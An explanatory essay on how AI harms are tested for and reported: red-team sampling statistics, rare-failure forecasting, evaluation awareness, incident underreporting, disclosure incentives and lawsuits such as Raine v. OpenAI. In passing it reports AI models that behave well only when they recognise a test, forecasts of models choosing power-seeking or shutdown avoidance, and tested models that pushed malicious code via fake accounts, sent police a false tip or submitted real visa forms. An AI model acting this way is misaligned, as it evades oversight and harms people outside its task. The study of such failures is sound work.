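Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests without a failure. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. A model can judge the answers instead, but it will also make mistakes. Kelly and colleagues used a second model to audit the answers that their automated judge had marked wrong, and it flagged about 3% of them as possibly correct. These were roughly 0.3% of all the answers in the study, a small error when even good models fail a few per cent of the questions. At the same rate, a judge would raise about 3,000 false alarms in a million answers from the medical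 chatbot, which would contain only one real failure.

Three million tests would produce about 9,000 of those alarms, which a pharmacist could check in 150 hours. Dangerous answers that the judge passed as safe would be harder to catch, because nobody would look at them again. The audit by Kelly and colleagues covered only answers marked wrong, so it does not show how common such misses are.

All of this assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Questions that a developer's staff make up are not a random sample, and red teams do not intend theirs to be.

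### Testing where failures are likely

Suppose, as before, that the chatbot is dangerous only to people with kidney disease, who account for 1 conversation in 100, and that it loses track of their illness in 1 of every 1,000 such conversations. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would include about 100 with kidney patients and have about a 10% chance of catching the failure. A red team that guessed where the problem lay could have testers pretend to have kidney disease in all 10,000 conversations. It would expect ten failures and almost certainly see at least one.

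To estimate how often ordinary conversations go wrong, the developer has to multiply the failure rate in testing by the share of conversations that involve kidney disease. Ten failures in 10,000 tests is a rate of one in 1,000. If one conversation in 100 involves kidney disease, the ordinary rate is one in 100,000, or 1,000 bad doses a week. If pharmacists catch nine in ten of those, 100 people are harmed each week. A developer can measure the share of kidney disease conversations from the records of an earlier product, but it may have little evidence to estimate it from before releasing the first product of its kind.

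Sometimes no such share exists, because a red team can use a computer to search for the input most likely to make a model fail. The search may end at something no patient would ever type. Jones and colleagues point out that such a search can turn up failures "too rare to ever come up in practice" and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

A developer worried about deliberate misuse should ask how much effort the easiest route to a harmful output takes, and a targeted search is a reasonable way to find out. The output's frequency in ordinary conversation is the wrong measure, because somebody who wants instructions for a weapon will keep trying and may read about other people's successes. For accidental harm, the developer also needs to know how often the failure happens, since the total harm, and so the case for a precaution, depends on it.

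### The same question, asked again

Chatbots usually select words partly at random, so the same question can get a safe answer one time and a dangerous answer another time. A test that asks each question once samples only one of the possible answers.

Angell and colleagues measured how often repeated sampling reveals harmful answers that a single try misses. They used 313 harmful requests, such as one for help with a deceptive email, and five small models trained to refuse such requests. For each request, they took the model's single most likely answer, then drew 10,000 random answers to the same wording. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests on the single try and to 74% at least once in the 10,000. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Qwen2.5-7B tied with Llama-3.1-8B on the single try but ended ten percentage points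 lower after repeated sampling, a difference the usual single-answer test would have missed.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues propose a shortcut called importance sampling. They make an altered copy of the model that gives harmful answers much more often, draw answers from the copy, and correct for the alteration. Each harmful answer *x* is given a weight of *p*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), where *p*(*x*) is the probability that the real model produces it and *q*(*x*) is the probability that the copy does. The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of answers drawn.

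Suppose a harmful answer has a probability of 1 in 100,000 from the real model and 1 in 10 from the copy. In 500 draws from the copy, it appears about 50 times. Each appearance counts as 1/10,000, so the total is 0.005, and dividing by 500 gives the real model's probability of 1 in 100,000. Five hundred draws from the real model would almost certainly not have included the harmful answer.

In their experiments, this method matched the results of brute force with a tenth to a twentieth of the samples, and it could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 answers. The comparison is less informative below that rate, because the brute-force figures came from 10,000 samples, which usually contain no examples of much rarer outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that methods for estimating very rare outputs can return zero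 or err consistently in one direction. They also argue that the choice of method should depend on the consequences of being wrong. In their tests on small models, methods that tended to overestimate did best when the scoring penalized underestimates more heavily, as a safety team would want.

The method also requires access to the model's internal workings, which the developer has but an outside tester with an ordinary account does not. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) addresses how to test without that access.

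Repeated testing also reveals rare failures on harmless questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions in families of four, with small changes such as different names or a rearranged picture. They tested 18 models without tools and sampled six answers to each question from each model. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. The researchers then calculated how often a model would get all sixteen answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The top five averaged 85.8%, so about one family in seven would contain at least one mistake.

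If mistakes were independent, the figure would have been even lower. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, scored 97.8% on a single try, which would imply about 70% over sixteen independent tries (0.978^16). It actually scored 92.4%, because it fails a few questions nearly every time and gets the rest right nearly every time. A red team testing that model would learn little by repeating questions and more by varying them. Other models are more erratic, and across all 18, steady and intermittent failures contributed about equally to the shortfall.

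Small changes to a question can greatly affect how often models fail. In one family of spatial reasoning questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same question, giving 78 wrong answers out of 108. The models gave only 11 wrong answers in total to the other three questions, which human reviewers had judged to follow the same logic. A tester who wrote one of those three would have concluded that the models could do the task.

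These percentages are not error rates for everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already failed. Misreading images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original questions in the final set right. The results are still worrying if a chatbot is used to read photographs of medicine labels, since someone who photographs the same packet every morning needs the right answer each time.

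### Forecasting from a small sample

Testing too few questions is usually a bigger problem than collecting too few answers to each. A developer may test 1,000 questions and then release a product that receives millions, and the most dangerous question may not be among the 1,000. Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tried to estimate how dangerous that question would be.

Their method starts with the elicitation probability, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to a given question shows the unwanted behaviour. Most questions have a probability near zero, and a few have a much higher one. The method takes only the ten highest probabilities in the test sample and applies extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the size of a hundred-year flood from a few decades of river levels.

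Jones and colleagues convert each probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises. If the highest probabilities follow the pattern the theory predicts for many kinds of data, the highest score among *n* questions rises linearly with log *n*. They fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of questions they expect after release.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer tests 1,000 questions. The worst question in a typical hundred has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing a bad answer, and the worst in the whole thousand has a 1 in 100 (10⁻²) chance. The exponent halved when the number of questions grew tenfold, and a straight line in ψ means it will keep halving with each further tenfold increase. The worst question in 10,000 should then have a 1 in 10 (10⁻¹) chance, and the worst in 100,000 about a 1 in 3 chance. A developer that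 asked its 1,000 questions once each would almost certainly see no bad answers, but it should expect around five if users asked 100,000 such questions once each.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from much larger ones. When they predicted the worst of 90,000 questions from 900, 86% of the forecasts about misuse fell within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72% over the whole range of sample sizes. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the data did so 72% of the time. This improvement is useful because underestimating the danger can lead a company to release something it shouldn't.

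The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. Since 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average (using a geometric mean). Many of these errors involved tiny probabilities, because the researchers were predicting the chance of one exact sentence. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, they drew at least 100 answers to each question and looked for useful instructions in any wording. The average error there was only a factor of about 1.5.

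The method also worked for a different kind of risk, that a model will seek power or avoid shutdown. The researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 sets of background instructions like those a business might give a model, such as telling it to act as a health assistant. They then gave the same model, under those instructions, multiple-choice questions about these behaviors. The forecasts of the highest chance of a bad choice were off by five percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the simpler method. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that choosing an answer on a questionnaire is not the same as acting on it.

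The researchers also used the forecasts to plan red-teaming, by predicting whether a cheap model asking many questions or an expensive model asking fewer would find the worst failure. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the difference between the options was large, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

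The forecast depends heavily on the assumption that test questions and real questions come from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when they don't, and they note that attackers adapt and that customers find new uses for a model. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording of a question could shift the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A second problem is that the forecast extrapolates much further than the experiments did. They extrapolated to at most a thousand times as many questions as in the sample, while going from 1,000 tests to the chatbot's 100 million weekly uses is a factor of 100,000.

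Later researchers have kept the idea and tried to improve the inputs. Angell and colleagues replaced the keywords and exact sentences with their own estimates of how often any harmful answer would appear, then used extreme value theory to predict average and worst-case harm on untested questions. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) addresses models that have been trained further after release. This matters because a hospital, for example, may adapt a model after its developer has tested it.

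A developer could reasonably use such a forecast to decide whether to test more before release, but would be unwise to use it to assure a regulator that a failure will happen fewer than ten times a year.

### Harms that testing does not reach

Running more tests reduces the uncertainty that comes from a small sample, but it doesn't help a team find a harm that isn't on its list or one that arises only under conditions it did not reproduce. Sidhu and colleagues give unexpected uses as one example of what a team cannot anticipate by testing before release.

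Jiao and colleagues studied 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and assigned each a main cause. The cause was more often misuse, governance or the setting in which people used the system than a defect in the model. Two of their cases show why testing individual answers would not have helped. At a school in Almendralejo, Spain, students used a commercial app to make fake nude images of girls in their class. The girls had never used the app, so safeguards meant to protect its users could not have protected them. In the other case, a fourteen-year-old boy killed himself after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. Jiao and colleagues argue that this kind of harm can build up without any single message crossing a safety threshold.

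Their classification is provisional, because the two people assigning causes agreed only moderately. Using incidents to judge red-teaming also has a more basic problem. If a red team finds a defect and the developer fixes it, no incident enters the record. The record therefore contains the failures that testing missed or that companies chose to accept, and a shortage of model defects in it could partly mean that model testing works.

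In principle, a team can test long conversations by simulating weeks of messages and judging the whole exchange, but each trial takes far more resources, so the team can run fewer of them. By the rule of three, 300 simulated relationships without a failure would not rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100.

If a model behaves well because it recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do for a customer. Suppose it recognises nine tests in ten and misbehaves only when it doesn't recognise the test. Then 10,000 clean tests provide only as much evidence as 1,000 unrecognised tests, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000. If it recognises every test, the results set no upper limit, however many tests the developer runs.

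Developers and evaluators take this possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and disagreed with the company mainly over whether such awareness had weakened the results of its alignment tests, which check whether a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic also disagree about whether the company's newer models behaved better than Claude Mythos 5 in cyber tests because of better training or because they were aware of being evaluated. Either explanation fits the test scores, but if awareness was the cause, the models could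 behave much worse after release.

Test conditions can also make a system look worse than the released product. Anthropic notes that cybersecurity evaluations normally run without the safeguards it includes in released models. That is a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the failure rate in such a test isn't the rate customers will face.

### How much the public sees

Developers publish some red-team findings in system cards and, for the gravest risks, in separate risk reports. Outsiders cannot tell what fraction this is, because companies do not publish a full list of the failures they found. The best evidence comes from reviewers who have seen more than the public has.

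Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) read the internal version of Anthropic's August report for METR and published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had concluded that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The reviewers' best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

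The internal version of the report contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so the omissions made the safeguards look better than they were. This is one fairly brief review of one company, based only on that company's own document, and it doesn't show that every omission flatters the developer. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or redact parts of it, but did neither.

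Anthropic did redact a later report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and its agreement allowed it to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, which they could not have told from an ordinary system card.

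The arrangement for Claude Mythos 5.1 gave METR less independence. METR drafted the summary that appeared in the system card, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. An outside evaluator's name on such a passage gives readers some assurance, but they can't see what changed between the draft and the published version.

There are good reasons to keep some results private. Publishing a question that gets weapon instructions out of a model is dangerous until the fault is fixed. Test questions also become less useful once developers can train on them, which is why Kelly and colleagues released only 112 of their 544. Outside researchers who send a developer a flaw report (a report of a weakness, whether or not it has caused harm) often wait to publish the details until a fix is ready.

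None of these reasons applies to basic numbers. Without publishing any test questions, a developer could state how many attempts its red team made, whether they were random or targeted, how many failed, how often the judge was wrong and how many faults remained at release. Without these numbers, readers can't tell whether a statement that testers found no dangerous doses rests on 300 random tests or three million. With 300 tests, there could still be up to a million bad answers a week, compared with up to a hundred for three million tests.

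## Why harms go unreported

Suppose the medical chatbot passes its tests, goes on sale and harms 100 people a week. For one of those injuries to appear in a public database, somebody has to notice it, connect it with AI, report it to a person or organisation able to record it, publish it and enter it in the database. The table uses invented rates to show how many of a week's injuries would get through each step up to publication.

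| Step | Share that pass | Injuries left |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot harms someone | | 100 |
| Somebody notices the harm | 50% | 50 |
| Somebody connects it with AI | 40% | 20 |
| Somebody tells a person or organisation able to record it | 10% | 2 |
| Somebody publishes it | 20% | 0.4 |

At these rates the public hears of about 21 injuries a year out of 5,200. Doubling any one of the four rates would double that number, but reporting has the most room to improve. If everybody who connected an injury with the chatbot told someone, and one report in five still reached the public, the public would hear of about 208 injuries a year. If every injury were noticed instead, and the other rates stayed the same, the public would hear of only about 42.

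### Harms that nobody notices

A dose that is slightly too high is harder to notice than an overdose that puts someone in hospital. It may leave an eighty-year-old woman dizzy for a year, and she and her doctor may blame her age. Slow harms to society, such as lost privacy and misinformation, are also "less obvious when an individual incident happens", though they add up to significant harm, according to Simon Mylius, a researcher affiliated with MIT FutureTech who is quoted in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026).

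Other victims have nothing to compare their treatment with. A job applicant whose CV a screening program wrongly rejects gets the same letter as every other rejected applicant. Trade secrecy can make such errors harder to find. Houston's school district rated teachers with software whose maker kept its method secret, so a teacher with a bad score could not check it for mistakes. The teachers' union sued, and in 2017 a federal judge let part of the case go ahead.

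Developers can also be slow to notice harms. In July 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The company did not detect this until late September (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

### Harms that nobody connects with AI

A victim who knows something went wrong may not know that AI was involved. *From Incidents to Insights* describes an incident in which people used pictures from Adobe's stock library without realising that AI had generated them and that they misrepresented real events. Similarly, a clinic might draft a leaflet with a chatbot, and a patient who followed it would assume a pharmacist had written it.

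Even people who recognise that AI was involved often cannot tell who developed it. Booth reports that more than a third of the incidents recorded since 2023 involve an unknown developer. When fraudsters advertise on Facebook with a faked video, journalists name Facebook's owner, Meta, but seldom find out which tool made the video.

Contracts can also make a harm hard to trace. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed meeting of 36 experts from government, industry and research in December 2025. The experts observed that confidentiality clauses typically stop the companies behind a product from seeing one another's data. If a hospital adapts the chatbot for its own patients, the developer knows how the model behaves while the hospital knows who fell ill, and each can plausibly blame the other.

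### Harms that nobody records

In the example, 20 people a week realize that the chatbot harmed them, and 18 of them don't tell anyone who could record it. Americans can report a suspected drug injury to the Food and Drug Administration and an injury from a toaster to the Consumer Product Safety Commission. McGregor notes that software has never faced that sort of scrutiny. The patient can fill in the company's feedback form or, if he knows of an incident database, report the harm there.

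People harmed by an AI system gain little by reporting it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) points out that reporting to the databases it examined is voluntary and unrewarded, and that privacy fears may put people off. Someone who asked a chatbot about an embarrassing illness to avoid asking a doctor is unlikely to describe it to a stranger on a web form.

Employees who know about a problem may have signed a promise to keep quiet. Kelsey Piper reported in *ChatGPT Can Talk, but OpenAI Employees Sure Can't* (Vox, 2024) that OpenAI had asked departing staff to agree never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the condition after the story appeared. Such an agreement can discourage people from talking about incidents even if it doesn't mention them.

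Companies have a legal reason to avoid recording harms. In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, a process called discovery. If a company has written an honest account of how its product hurt someone, the victim's lawyer could use it as evidence. McGregor believes this is why companies have not shared their failures. Many instead collect what he calls "incident analogues", such as user complaints and bug reports. A company might then record a complaint about a wrong dose as "inaccurate answer" without noting that the customer spent two nights in hospital.

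Some evidence on why harms go unreported comes from cybersecurity. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insuring AI, reports that after cyberattacks, companies and their insurers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and withhold the technical findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence, so nobody else can learn from them.

### Publication and cataloguing

A harm reported to a company or regulator may never become public. Companies often settle claims on condition that the victim keeps the terms private, and a claim settled before anyone files a lawsuit may leave no public record. If a company settles after a lawsuit is filed, the complaint remains public, but the settlement can prevent a trial at which the evidence would come out. For example, Character.AI, a maker of companion chatbots, settled a case over a teenager's suicide after the case had been in the news.

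Journalists also choose which stories to report, and *From Incidents to Insights* cites research suggesting that they favour surprising or controversial cases. They would report the first man poisoned by a chatbot's advice, but probably not the fortieth. Suppose that driverless-car crashes passed the four steps in the table at rates of 90%, 80%, 50% and 80%. About 29% of crashes would become public, compared with 0.4% of wrong doses. If the two were equally common, the public would hear of 72 crashes for every wrong dose and could easily conclude that driverless cars were the bigger danger.

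A published story enters an incident database only if somebody submits it. According to *From Incidents to Insights*, people submit only a very small fraction of press reports to the AI Incident Database, and nearly all the submitted reports are in English. A poisoning covered only by a Portuguese-language newspaper in Recife will probably never appear there.

Cataloguing can also make repeated harm look smaller than it is. The AI Incident Database lists variants, or new cases of a known failure, under the first incident. All 21 published injuries in a year could therefore be counted as one by a researcher who counted entries. However, a variant does not need press coverage, so the database could accept the other 5,179 injuries if anyone submitted them.

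### *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with OpenAI's ChatGPT. His father, Matthew Raine (2025), told a US Senate subcommittee in his written testimony, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, that the family had thought of ChatGPT as a study tool and "only found out by chance." About a week after Adam's death, they got into his phone to look for bullying or trouble on social media and found the conversations.

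Everyone around Adam knew of his death at once, but its link to AI would have been missed if his parents had been unable to unlock his phone or had stopped after reading his text messages. His death would then have appeared in official statistics as a teenage suicide, with nothing to connect it to a chatbot.

OpenAI had information that the parents lacked. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) summarises the complaint they filed on August 26, 2025, four and a half months after the death. The family alleges that the company's automated systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. Flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. Yet the last image he uploaded, which showed what he was about to do, received a risk score of 0%.

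Matthew Raine testified that in such cases OpenAI does not notify parents, the authorities, or regulators. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the company cited users' privacy as its reason for not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement. This is a serious concern, since people in distress may stop confiding in a chatbot that might call the police, but it isn't a reason to withhold weekly totals without names from a regulator.

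OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In a court filing that November, it argued that the chatbot had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot his suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

Once the first family, the Raines, had sued, it became easier to see that theirs might not be the only case. Their lawyer, Jay Edelson, said he would use discovery to find out how many other incidents there had been (CafeMom, *Parent Sue OpenAI After Teen Son Dies by Suicide as Disturbing ChatGPT Details Emerge*, 2025). In early 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, including the Raines', partly to deal with shared discovery (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused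 suicides*, 2026). That October, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought new complaints against OpenAI within a week. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes a variety of claims, so the number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of people harmed in any one way.

Lawsuits are good at uncovering documents, but they work only for some harms. The Raines had a terrible loss, a complete record of the conversations and a law firm willing to take the case. A patient who spends two nights in hospital and recovers may have kept the conversation too, but his claim would probably be worth less than the cost of pursuing it.

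### Harms that were expected

According to The Independent, OpenAI said after the lawsuit that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones. The Raines' complaint describes Adam's death as "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case". Whatever a court decides, the two statements point to a general problem with foreseeable harms. Once a company has recorded a weakness as a known limitation, its engineers learn nothing new from further examples, and an employee handling a complaint can mark it "known issue" and close it.

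Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had found damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets after earlier flights, and they came to accept it because nothing terrible had followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), a study of AI agents that broke rules, includes her work among the theories that might help explain such failures.

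Monitoring can miss expected harms too. If the chatbot's developer expects 100 injuries a week and sets an alarm to go off at 150, no one will investigate the injuries in a normal week. Outsiders, by contrast, usually see only one case each. Hoefer remarks that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, whereas a collection of them starts to reveal patterns. If everyone dismisses the case they saw, no one will have a collection to examine.

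Reporting a foreseeable harm also carries more legal risk than reporting a completely new kind of failure, which a company can say nobody foresaw. A company that reports its three-hundredth wrong dose is admitting that it knew about the previous 299, which could help a victim prove negligence. Because new failures are safer to report and more likely to interest journalists, a record built from voluntary reports and news stories will probably overrepresent them.

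### Why silence does not give a company away

Economic theory gives a reason to expect companies to disclose nearly everything. Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) set out this argument, now called the unravelling argument.

Imagine five rival chatbots that harm 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 people a week. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. If all five stay silent, customers assume the average, 50, so the developers with 0 and 25 gain by publishing. The three still silent average 75, so the developer with 50 publishes. That raises the average of the last two to 87.5, so the developer with 75 publishes too. Only the developer with 100 is still silent, and customers can work out its figure from that.

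AI companies do not behave like this. One explanation, from Ronald Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), is that outsiders often can't tell whether a silent company is hiding bad news or has no news.

The result changes if there are five more developers that have never measured their injuries and whose chatbots also harm 50 people a week on average. The developers with 0, 25 and 50 injuries a week still publish. The silent group is now the five that don't know their figures and the two with 75 and 100, so its average is (5 × 50 + 75 + 100) ÷ 7, or about 61. The developers with 75 and 100 look safer if they stay silent than if they publish, so the unravelling stops.

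Companies that never measured harms have made it easier for those that did to keep quiet. McGregor's "incident analogues" can have the same effect within a single company, because a developer that records complaints without asking whether anyone was hurt can truthfully say it has no injury figures. Until Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI, the public had no way of knowing how often the company's software had flagged his messages, so its silence about the flags aroused no suspicion.

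Requiring every developer to count injuries, even without publishing the results, would make it harder to hide behind silence, because customers would know that a silent developer had a figure. But this would not be enough by itself, because customers would also have to notice the silence and assume the worst, and few people check injury statistics before asking a chatbot about their medication.

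### The cost of owning up

Both arguments leave out the cost of disclosure. A company that reports an injury may face a fine, lawsuits and lost customers. In Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell's model, from *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), people who have broken a rule report themselves if the penalty for doing so is no higher than the penalty they could expect for staying silent. An authority can set the penalty for reporting equal to that expected penalty, keep the same deterrent and spend less on investigations.

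A company that cares only about money reports a harm when reporting costs less than the cost of being caught concealing it multiplied by the probability of being caught. If reporting costs $2 million and being caught costs $10 million, with a 10% chance of being caught, concealment costs an average of $1 million, which is $1 million less than reporting.

A regulator could make reporting cheaper than concealment by raising the chance of discovery above 20%, raising the cost of being caught above $20 million or bringing the cost of reporting below $1 million. The last is difficult because regulators don't control all of that cost. If $1.5 million of it comes from lost customers, concealment would still be cheaper even if the regulator waived every fine. A safe harbour, which spares those who report some of the legal consequences, wouldn't reduce that loss either.

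Repeated harm should make concealment less worthwhile. Suppose that one report would cover the whole fault, and that each injury has an independent 10% chance of exposing the concealment. After two injuries, the company has a 19% chance (1 − 0.9²) of being caught, and concealment still costs slightly less than reporting. After three, the chance is 27% and the expected cost of concealment is $2.7 million, which is more than the cost of reporting. With 100 injuries a week, the company should report before the end of the first day.

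The assumption that one injury exposes the concealment is doubtful. A newspaper story about a man who took the wrong dose does not reveal that the company knew about other cases. If each case looks isolated, *q* can stay low however many cases there are.

The company's calculation also leaves out the benefit to others who could learn from its mistake. Miles Brundage and others pointed out in a 2020 paper that an organisation that shares an incident bears the costs, while the benefits are spread widely (quoted in a collection of sources on AI incident reporting by Stein-Perlman, Lodemann and colleagues). If news of the dosing fault would prevent $1 million of harm at each of five rivals, reporting would be worth $5 million to others, but the company would still save $1 million by saying nothing.

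Most people in the field say they favour reporting. In a 2023 survey by Jonas Schuett and others, from the same collection, 96% of 51 respondents agreed that leading AI developers should report accidents and near misses to the appropriate government bodies and to one another. Respondents risked nothing by agreeing, so the result is weak evidence of what a company would do with $1 million at stake.

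### What a warning tells competitors

A company may also worry about what its rivals will learn. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds solid evidence that its AI has a dangerous capability. Publishing a warning helps other people protect themselves, but dangerous capabilities are more common in advanced models, so a rival may conclude that the laboratory is ahead and speed up its own research. A laboratory with a valuable lead loses more from being chased, so it stays silent more often.

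This can undermine a reward for reporting. In one example that fits the model, half of the laboratories that find a hazard are advanced. Without the reward, 20% of the advanced laboratories and 30% of the others issue a warning, and a rival speeds up after half of the warnings. A government then offers a reward that raises the benefit of warning by a fifth. The shares that warn rise to 24% and 36%, but rivals now speed up after 60% of warnings. As a result, the share of hazards that lead a rival to speed up rises from 12.5% to 18%, an increase of 44%.

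Ding supports the model with mathematics and examples, and acknowledges that public records can't show whether one company's warning changed another's plans. The model also fits some incidents much better than others. It fits an AI that can break into well-defended computers, because news of that ability suggests that its developer is ahead. When a chatbot confuses milligrams with micrograms, which doesn't suggest a lead, fear of lawsuits is a more likely reason for silence.

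### Companies that speak up

Some companies do report incidents voluntarily. Hoefer writes that in 2026 a model Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website, and that Anthropic itself reported this to the government. In April, the company had announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious weaknesses in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started a project to help defenders fix the weaknesses.

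A laboratory may warn about its model to protect people or to gain publicity. Ding recounts that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the April announcement "fear-based marketing". As a competitor, Altman has his own reasons to say so, but a warning that a model is dangerously capable does also advertise the model. In Ding's analysis, if a laboratory's only benefit is a lower risk of an accident that would hurt it too, the warnings it chooses to give reduce the overall risk, even allowing for rivals that speed up. If it also gains publicity or a subsidy, its warnings may not reduce the overall risk.

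A company may also speak up because it expects the story to come out. *From Incidents to Insights* found only five official responses in which a company had come forward with its own statement. They included Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages on Twitter, and a report from the maker of a security robot that had collided with a toddler in a shopping centre. In these cases the companies could hardly deny what had happened. This fits the reporting calculation, because when the public already knows about an incident, *q* is close to 100% and the company gains nothing by concealing it.

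The same researchers also found tentative evidence that organisations get a fuller response than individual users. Microsoft opened an official investigation within a month of one incident that harmed an organisation, whereas after the Tay incident it promised to learn and improve. An organisation has lawyers and its own computer records, and can be an important customer. A patient who took the wrong dose at home usually has none of these advantages.

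Voluntary disclosures are weak evidence about the incidents that companies do not report. Lemieux and Abouzeid, who analysed 18 incidents involving AI agents, caution that their record is "selected by disclosure" and cannot be used to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. A developer that announces a break-in by one of its models may still not report complaints about wrong doses.

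## Measuring how much is missing from the record

In the example so far, the medical chatbot harms 5,200 people a year and the public hears of about 21. Someone studying a real chatbot would have only the second number. To estimate the first, they would need to know what share of injuries reaches the record, and nobody has measured that share for AI. Researchers have had to study it indirectly, starting with what the databases contain.

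### The latest counts

Allmendinger and colleagues counted 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to 6 September 2026 in the three main public collections. The AI Incident Database and AIAAIC accounted for 2,872, and the OECD's monitor for the other 6,129. The researchers merged records of the same event and used language models to discard OECD entries that described no actual harm or in which AI played no real role.

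Other totals look similar but count different things. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) got 9,705 records by adding the same three collections without removing duplicates. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 the OECD's monitor alone listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, while the AI Incident Database listed 1,460 incidents.

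The OECD's number is higher partly because of how its software groups articles. It processes the news in four-day windows, so a story that returns to the news a month later, for example because a family sues, can be counted as a second incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for American cases from 2025 that linked chatbots with self-harm and found 77 matching entries. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, three cases remained.

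The AI Incident Database can also undercount the people harmed, since one entry may cover many victims. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which catalogues failures involving AI agents, likewise gives a malware campaign a single record however many victims it had. The number of entries can therefore be well above or well below the number of people harmed.

### Why a rising count does not show rising risk

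The number of incidents recorded in a year depends on how much people use AI, how often a use causes harm, and what share of the harms reaches the record:

recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share recorded

For the chatbot, the record would show about 21 incidents a year (5.2 billion uses × a 1 in a million chance of injury × 0.4% of injuries recorded). Suppose that over the next year its use triples, a better model halves the risk of each use, and a well-known lawsuit leads journalists to cover twice the share of injuries. Recorded incidents would triple to about 62. Nobody could tell from the record alone that each use had become half as dangerous, or that actual injuries had risen by only half, from 5,200 to 7,800.

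The share of incidents recorded also depends on a few people. By mid-2026 the AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions, and 123 named contributors had sent 84% of them. If one of these contributors took an interest in voice-cloning scams, the database could show a rise in them that year even if the scams had become no more common. *The Agent Incident Registry* gets its largest block of entries from one independent research site, and it warns that its counts "track who publishes" and cannot show how often incidents occur.

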